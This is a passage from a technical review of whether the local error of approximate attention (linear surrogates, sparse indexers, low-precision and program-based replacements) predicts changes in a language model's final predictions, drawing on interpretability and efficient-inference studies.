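The vector B contains the simple measures: the lengths of the text and the answer and, for each head, the average entropy, the score variance, the weight on the first token and ‖y − v̄‖. G contains each head's average output gap.

*Conditional probing* (2021) provides a template. One classifier receives B and G, the other receives B with zeros in place of G, and the difference in their cross-entropy on new texts estimates how much information G adds to B. Comparing a classifier based only on the gap with one based only on entropy wouldn't show this, because the two could do equally well using either the same information or entirely different information.

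B should also include squares and products of its entries. When the scores have a small spread, some gaps are close to σ⁴, so the gap could appear useful in a purely linear model only because it supplies the square of the variance.

As a control, researchers could shuffle the gaps among answers with similar length and entropy and fit the model again. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict which internal states lead to success when copied into another run, and states from some positions succeed more often than others. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position leaves only that position effect for a probe to learn. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

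The data set would have to be large. Volodichev and colleagues ran a related comparison, adding attention statistics to classifiers that already used hidden states or output probabilities. The additions significantly improved detection in 6 of 12 combinations of benchmark and model, but the differences were uncertain because there were only 150 to 546 independent groups of test examples. They also found that a classifier given only the words of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.84 on one benchmark before they filtered it, so B should probably include a prediction based on wording.

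Finally, the regression needs several surrogates. If the output gaps of both the centred linear surrogate and a trained feature map improved predictions, the information would probably come from the model. If only one of them did, the result would be more consistent with the sceptical view.

### Explaining a score instead of approximating it

Even a gap that passed this test wouldn't explain why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address that question directly. They work at Anthropic and use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few recurring directions, called features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. An attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the query's position and one from the key's, so it splits into a sum over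 pairs of features:

score = Σ over f, g of a_f b_g (u_fᵀ W u_g) + bias and error terms

Here a_f and b_g are the strengths of features f and g at the two positions, u_f and u_g are their directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether bananas are yellow. In one group of heads, features for "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side raise the score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In another group, the effects are reversed. When the researchers weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the inputs to these heads, the first group stopped attending to "banana", the second group started, and the answer changed from yes to no. A linear surrogate might have had a large gap on both groups, but it could not have shown that these heads check whether a statement is true.

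However, the method explains attention scores, not the weights computed from them. A token's weight also depends on every other token's score, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that lower the competing tokens' scores. The objection about trained surrogates also applies, since a sparse autoencoder is a trained approximation. But whatever the features miss appears as a separate error term, and the researchers can test an explanation by changing the features and observing the effect on the model's answer. Comparing exact and linear attention provides no equivalent of this test unless someone also intervenes on the model.

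### A cheap scorer inside the model

Some recent models come with an approximation of their own attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a "lightning indexer" that scores every earlier token and passes only the best 2,048 on to the main attention. For the query at position t, the indexer gives token i the score

Iₜᵢ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ ReLU(qₜⱼ · kᵢ)

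where j runs over a small number of indexer heads. Each head has its own query and weight w, but all of them share one key per token. This isn't linear attention, because ReLU acts on the dot product and the query can't move outside the sum over tokens. The computation still grows with the square of the text's length, although *IndexCache* (2026) puts its cost per operation an order of magnitude below that of the main attention.

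DeepSeek in effect trained the indexer to minimize a weight gap. The company froze an existing model, summed the exact attention weights of all heads in each layer, and minimized the KL divergence between that total and the softmax of the indexer's scores. Training took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. The final loss would indicate which layers are hard for a lightweight scorer to predict, but not which heads, because their weights were added together.

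The comparison is harder to interpret in the next stage, when DeepSeek trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with attention restricted to the indexer's selection. The model could adapt to what the indexer finds, and the divergence covers only the selected tokens, so it would miss anything important that the indexer overlooked. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) avoided both problems by adding indexers to four frozen Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

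An indexer's choices identify particular tokens, which the size of a gap does not. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when a question was about one line in a long text, the indexer in layer 26 selected tokens from that line far more often than tokens from the distractors. *LISA* (2026) found that a related indexer selected mostly recent tokens, punctuation and attention sinks, and cautions that such examples don't prove that an indexer recovers the full attention distribution.

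A better test is the share of the exact attention weight that falls on the selected tokens. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) use it in *LatentIndex* to compare indexers on DeepSeek-V3.2 and another large model. Its results can differ greatly from those of counting the tokens that two selections share. *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) compares an indexer that stores its keys in three bits per number with the same indexer at full precision. On texts of about 32,000 tokens, only 67% of their selections coincided, but the three-bit version's selection held 96.7% as much attention weight as the full-precision version's, because most of the tokens they disagreed on received little weight.

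## Whether a local gap predicts a change in the model's output

An output gap shows that a surrogate's output differs from that of exact attention at one head or layer, but not that using the surrogate there would change the model's predictions. The views differ most sharply on whether it would. If large gaps mark exact look-up, replacing attention where they occur should damage the answers that need look-up, whereas if the gap mostly reflects properties of the approximation, many of these replacements should do no damage.

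### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head gives two tokens the weights 0.9 and 0.1, while the surrogate gives each of them 0.5. The KL divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.37 nats. Each set sums to one, so the outputs differ by 0.4(v₁ − v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the tokens' values. If both values are (3, 1), exact attention and the surrogate both return (3, 1), and the output gap is zero. If the second value is (1, 1) instead, exact attention returns (2.8, 1), the surrogate returns (2, 1), and the gap is 0.8.

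Exactly equal value vectors occur in real models. Llama encodes position only in its queries and keys, so in the first layer every occurrence of a token has the same value vector. A surrogate can divide the attention weight wrongly among the occurrences of "the" in that layer without affecting the output.

Lian, Zhai and Liu (2026), in *RefineKV*, derive a more general formula. Their method speeds up text generation by replacing a block of 32 tokens with its average key and average value wherever this should do little harm. If it replaces every block, the error in a head's output is

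y − ŷ = Σ_C (p_C − p̂_C) v_C + Σ_C p̂_C (v_C − v̄_C)

where C runs over the blocks, p_C and p̂_C are a block's total weight under exact and approximate attention, v_C is the attention-weighted average of its values, and v̄_C is their plain average. The first sum comes from putting weight on the wrong blocks. The second comes from distorted values, because a plain average ignores which tokens in the block matter most. If all the values are equal, both sums are zero. They can also cancel each other, so a small output gap doesn't guarantee that either is small.

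### From one layer to the final prediction

The rest of the model can shrink or enlarge an error before it reaches the predictions. A trained matrix, the output projection, first combines the outputs of a layer's heads. If e_h is the error of head h and W_h is the part of the matrix that applies to it, the layer's total error is

δ = Σ_h W_h e_h

Errors from different heads can cancel or reinforce each other. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) points out that the effect of even a single head's error on the loss depends on the error's direction.

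The layer then adds its result to the vector it received, which is called a residual connection. The next layer rescales the sum to a standard length before using it. Suppose the sum should be (10, 0). An error of (1, 0) only lengthens the vector, so rescaling removes it. An error of (0, 1) is just as long, but it turns the vector by about 6 degrees, which rescaling doesn't correct.

For small errors, the effect on the predictions is approximately

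KL(p‖p̂) ≈ ½ δᵀ H δ

where p and p̂ are the next-token probabilities with exact attention and with the surrogate, and the matrix H describes how strongly the probabilities respond to a change in each direction. There is no first-order term because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0. The output gap ignores H and treats all directions alike. Suppose H has the entries 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An error of (0.1, 0) then costs 0.5 nats, and an error of (0, 0.5) costs 0.125 nats. The second error is five times as long and does a quarter of the damage.

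### Near-perfect linearity between layers

The size of a layer's contribution matters too, as an older result illustrates. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected the vectors that enter and leave each layer of several language models and fitted the best linear map from one set to the other. They scored the fit as

1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

where X and Y contain the incoming and outgoing vectors, centred and scaled to a total length of one. The scores were around 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

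However, the residual connection carries most of each vector through the layer unchanged, which is a linear operation. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the incoming vectors and scored only what each layer had added, linearity fell significantly. The score for the full vector can be 0.99 even if the linear map predicts none of what the layer adds. For example, if the addition is a tenth as long as the incoming vector and completely unrelated to it, the score is 1 − 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99.

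If an attention layer's addition is a tenth the size of the outgoing vector, a surrogate that gets half of the addition wrong has a large gap relative to the layer's own output but changes the outgoing vector by only 5%. Such an error may still matter. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that some layers of one model had rare but very large errors, and suggested that strongly nonlinear processing of a few tokens might strongly influence the model's behaviour.

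### A few heads with most of the error

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeCo-Attention*, studied a different approximation, in which a video generator rounds its queries and keys to four bits. The formula is still softmax attention, but each score has an error eⱼ. If ē is the average of these errors, weighted by the exact attention weights aⱼ, the head's output should change by about

Σⱼ aⱼ (eⱼ − ē) vⱼ

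as long as the differences eⱼ − ē are well below 1. He and colleagues tested this first-order formula on two models, using all layers and then only the three layers most sensitive to rounding. For the median head, it missed by 6% to 29% of the actual output error. With all heads pooled, it missed by 68% to 98%.

The two results are compatible if a few heads account for most of the error. For example, nine heads might each have an output error of 1, with the formula off by 0.1, while a tenth has an error of 30, with the formula off by 27. The median miss is then 10%, but the pooled miss, calculated from sums of squares, is 90%. A typical head's gap would be almost no help in estimating this layer's total error.

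Averaging over layers causes a similar problem. The table compares four low-precision attention programs on two models, Wan2.2 and MiniMax-H3. The errors are percentages of the exact output. Video match is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, and higher values mean the finished video is closer to the one made with 16-bit attention.

| Program | Wan2.2: three sensitive layers | Wan2.2: all layers | Wan2.2: video match | MiniMax-H3: three sensitive layers | MiniMax-H3: all layers | MiniMax-H3: video match |
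|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCo-Attention | 2.80 | 3.73 | 19.42 | 6.32 | 4.40 | 17.22 |
| VC-Attention, 8-bit scores | 3.67 | 2.64 | 18.53 | 6.65 | 2.85 | 17.70 |
| SageAttention2, 8-bit scores | 13.03 | 4.10 | 17.45 | 21.23 | 4.55 | 16.98 |
| 4-bit scores, uncorrected | 30.56 | 10.57 | 15.34 | 28.92 | 10.69 | 14.47 |

Local error predicted the result here only when the differences were large. The uncorrected program has by far the largest errors and the worst videos on both models. The other two differ less in error. On Wan2.2, DeCo-Attention produces the closer match despite a higher average error over all layers, apparently because it has lower error in the sensitive ones. On MiniMax-H3, it also has slightly lower error in the sensitive layers, but VC-Attention produces the closer match.

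### Errors that build up

When surrogates replace attention in many layers, their errors combine. *Federated Attention* (2025) bounds the total error for a system that splits a text across several devices. Each device computes attention over its own part, and the devices pool their keys and values only in some layers. Each layer without pooling adds a new error, and the later layers amplify it.

The same local gaps can have very different effects on a model's predictions. Suppose a model has 32 layers and each adds an error of 1%. If later layers leave the size of these errors unchanged, the total is at most 32%. If each later layer enlarges them by 5%, the limit is 75%, and if each shrinks them by 5%, it is 16%. These limits assume that all the errors point the same way. If their directions were unrelated and later layers didn't change their size, the total would be nearer 6%.

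*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) presents a method that predicts the average attention output for each type of token from the average vectors of all types. When given the correct vectors at each layer, the method made predictions that had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to 0.87 with the true outputs, depending on the model. When each layer instead used the approximation's results from the previous layer, small errors accumulated. The largest error at each step came from approximating the feed-forward networks rather than attention, and in Llama-3.2-3B almost all of the final error originated in the feed-forward network in layer 1.

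### Errors that other heads repair

Compensation can instead make the output change less than a local gap would suggest. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer at a time in a language model and found that another layer then compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts.

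*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much other components compensate when a single head is removed from Pythia-1B, a small open model, using a million tokens of text. If a head directly adds 2 to a token's score, and removing the head lowers that score by only 1.2, other components have made up the remaining 0.8. Other components compensated for many heads in later layers, though imperfectly and by amounts that varied from token to token.

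Some repair comes from heads that normally counteract the head being tested. In a sentence-completion task, three heads in GPT-2 Small copy the right name to the output, and two others suppress it. Disabling the copying heads leaves the other two with less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in this task to those two heads.

A surrogate could fail completely on a head that normally contributes a lot to the output and still have a small replacement effect, because backup heads could compensate. Replacing the head together with its likely backups would be a better test, but this requires finding the backups first.

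### Closer to exact attention, further from the right answer

The most direct evidence comes from *Counterexamples to Local Reconstruction Gain as a Proxy for Final Fidelity* (Hoshi, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026). They started with models whose attention used only 84 tokens of a 65,536-token prompt for each query, plus any tokens already generated. In one layer at a time, they added a low-compute estimate of the omitted tokens' contribution. One kind of estimate used a trained map with positive features, and the other, called RESA, needed no training. They measured whether the layer's output moved closer to that of exact attention on the same inputs, and whether the final predictions moved closer to the full model's.

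The experiment covered 36 combinations of model, estimate, layer and task. The layer's output clearly improved in 26 of them, but in five of those the final predictions clearly got worse. Two of the five remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and both recurred on new prompts. In one of these two, the trained estimate typically cut the squared error of the layer's output by 38%, yet the divergence of the final predictions rose by 4.6%. Moving the layer's output partway toward the exact output made the predictions worse, even though using exact attention in the same layer lowered the divergence by 4.7%.

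The matrix H may explain this, because an estimate can remove most of an error while adding a small one in a direction that affects the output much more. With the entries 100 and 1 used above, replacing an error of (0, 1) with one of (0.2, 0.5) cuts the squared length by 71% but raises the effect on the output from 0.5 to 2.1 nats.

These reversals seem to be uncommon. Both confirmed cases involved the same summarization task and the smaller of the two models in the screen, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The other three cases did not recur on new prompts. In a follow-up with an 8-billion-parameter model, one of 18 combinations showed a reversal.

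Hoshi and colleagues also found local error useful for deciding where to switch off the estimates. They did so in every layer where the estimates had made the output worse, on average, on unrelated texts. This improved the final predictions in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the resulting models were better than models with no estimates in only three comparisons, and worse in five.

Errors measured earlier in the calculation predict changes in the output less well. Dewage, Pensky and De Silva (2026), in *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, rounded one query, key, value or output matrix at a time in nine language models. Among matrices of the same type, the error in the matrix explained a median of 4% of the variance in the change in perplexity. Weighting each error by the typical size of the input it multiplies, which brings the measure closer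 to an output gap, raised the median from 6% to 20% for value matrices. The median stayed at about 4% for query and key matrices, whose errors go through the exponential. In seven of the nine models, the best predictor of the change in perplexity was the matrix's layer.

### When local error is a good guide

RefineKV's results are the best argument that local error matters to the model's output. Lian and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much each block adds to the output error and used it to choose which blocks to read exactly. They compared this with simpler rules on recall from texts of about 128,000 tokens, with Llama-3.1-8B reading the same number of tokens each time. Choosing blocks by the error limit scored 70.3, compared with 59.4 for choosing them by their share of attention and 47.2 for choosing them by the spread of their scores. Full attention scored 73.4. A better estimate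 of local error led to better answers, even though the derivation covers only a single head and leaves out the effect of later layers.

The harm still depended on the task. When Lian and colleagues allowed ten times as much estimated error per block, the score on learning from examples in the prompt rose from 75.0 to 76.0 (full attention scored 77.0). On recall and reranking, the same change lowered the score from 75.1 to 40.8 (full attention scored 76.4).

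Neural Block Linearization, a method for compressing language models, relies on local error more heavily. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, replace whole attention layers with a fixed linear map, ŷ = Wx + b, which they fit by least squares to the original model's activations. This surrogate is cruder than linear attention, because it uses only the token's own vector x and moves no information between positions. To choose layers, they rank them by an upper bound on the share of the output's variance that the map misses:

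error share ≤ Σᵢ (1 − ρᵢ²)

where the ρᵢ are the canonical correlations, which measure how well linear combinations of the inputs predict linear combinations of the outputs. The true share can't exceed 1, since the map can always return the average output. With 4,096 terms, the bound falls below 1 only if the average ρᵢ² is above 0.9997, so its practical use is to rank layers.

The compressed models worked well without retraining. The table compares their results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, with those of a method that deletes attention layers. The average covers eight benchmarks, including MMLU.

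| Attention layers changed | Average, linear map | Average, deleted | MMLU, linear map | MMLU, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| 8 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| 12 | 69.1 | 67.9 | 64.8 | 63.3 |
| 16 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 39.1 | 27.2 |

Low local error identified layers the model could do without on these tests. But with eight layers changed, deleting attention worked just as well, so those layers may have contributed little. The two methods also choose layers by different criteria, so the comparison is less exact.

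The benchmarks were MMLU, two sets of ARC science questions, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA and WinoGrande. None tests recall from a long text. BoolQ supplies only a short passage, and MMLU depends on the small look-up that Bick and colleagues traced to layer 17 of this same model. The collapse on MMLU between 12 and 16 replaced layers would make sense if the last four included a look-up layer. On recall tasks, Li and colleagues found that choosing layers by hidden-state error did worse than spacing them evenly, so the success of Neural Block Linearization may not extend to tasks that need recall.

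### Replacing heads with short programs

Replacement can also test an explanation of a head. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of a head's attention weights and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the weights from the text alone. A typical program might put most of the weight on the first token or the previous one. They scored each program by the overlap between its predicted weights â and the real weights a, Σ min(a, â) / Σ max(a, â), which is 1 for a perfect match. If the real weights were 0.9 and 0.1 and the program predicted 0.5 and 0.5, it would score 0.6/1.4, or 0.43.

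They then ran the models with the programs' weights in place of the real ones, starting with the best-matched heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs with higher overlap did less damage, so in this experiment a local measure based on weights alone predicted the effect of replacement.

Hayes and colleagues ran two controls that make the result easier to interpret. In the first, they gave heads programs from the wrong category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after they replaced only 5% to 10% of the heads. In the second, they set the heads' outputs to zero. This did less harm, so a bad surrogate can be worse than removing the head's output. In GPT-2 and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the matched programs did better than zeroing at every level tested.

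In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the effects of replacing heads with programs and with zeros were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. On question-answering tests, the two methods gave nearly the same scores until roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's had been replaced. Many of these heads probably attend to a sink and contribute little, so successfully replacing them with programs doesn't confirm that the programs describe anything the model uses. The same is true of a linear surrogate that performs no better than deletion.

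### Unfamiliar inputs

Replacement has a flaw of its own, because later layers receive vectors that may be unlike any in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a model's internal vectors outside their natural range. If predictions become much worse after a replacement, the model may have depended on the exact attention, or the later layers may work poorly on unfamiliar vectors. The second effect probably explains some of the damage from the wrong-category programs.

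A successful intervention can also mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that the success can come through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. It also cites work showing that interactions between components distort the measured effect more as the altered vectors move further from the originals.

Researchers could check whether the replacement pushes the model outside its normal range by introducing the surrogate gradually. If y is the exact attention output and ŷ is the surrogate's, they would pass y + t(ŷ − y) to the next step and raise t from 0 to 1. While the error is small, the divergence of the predictions should grow as t², so halving t should cut it to a quarter. A sudden jump near t = 1 would suggest that the model has left its normal range. A second control would add a random error of the same length as ŷ − y. If this changed the predictions as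 much as the surrogate's error did, the replacement effect would reflect the size of the error more than the surrogate's specific mistakes.
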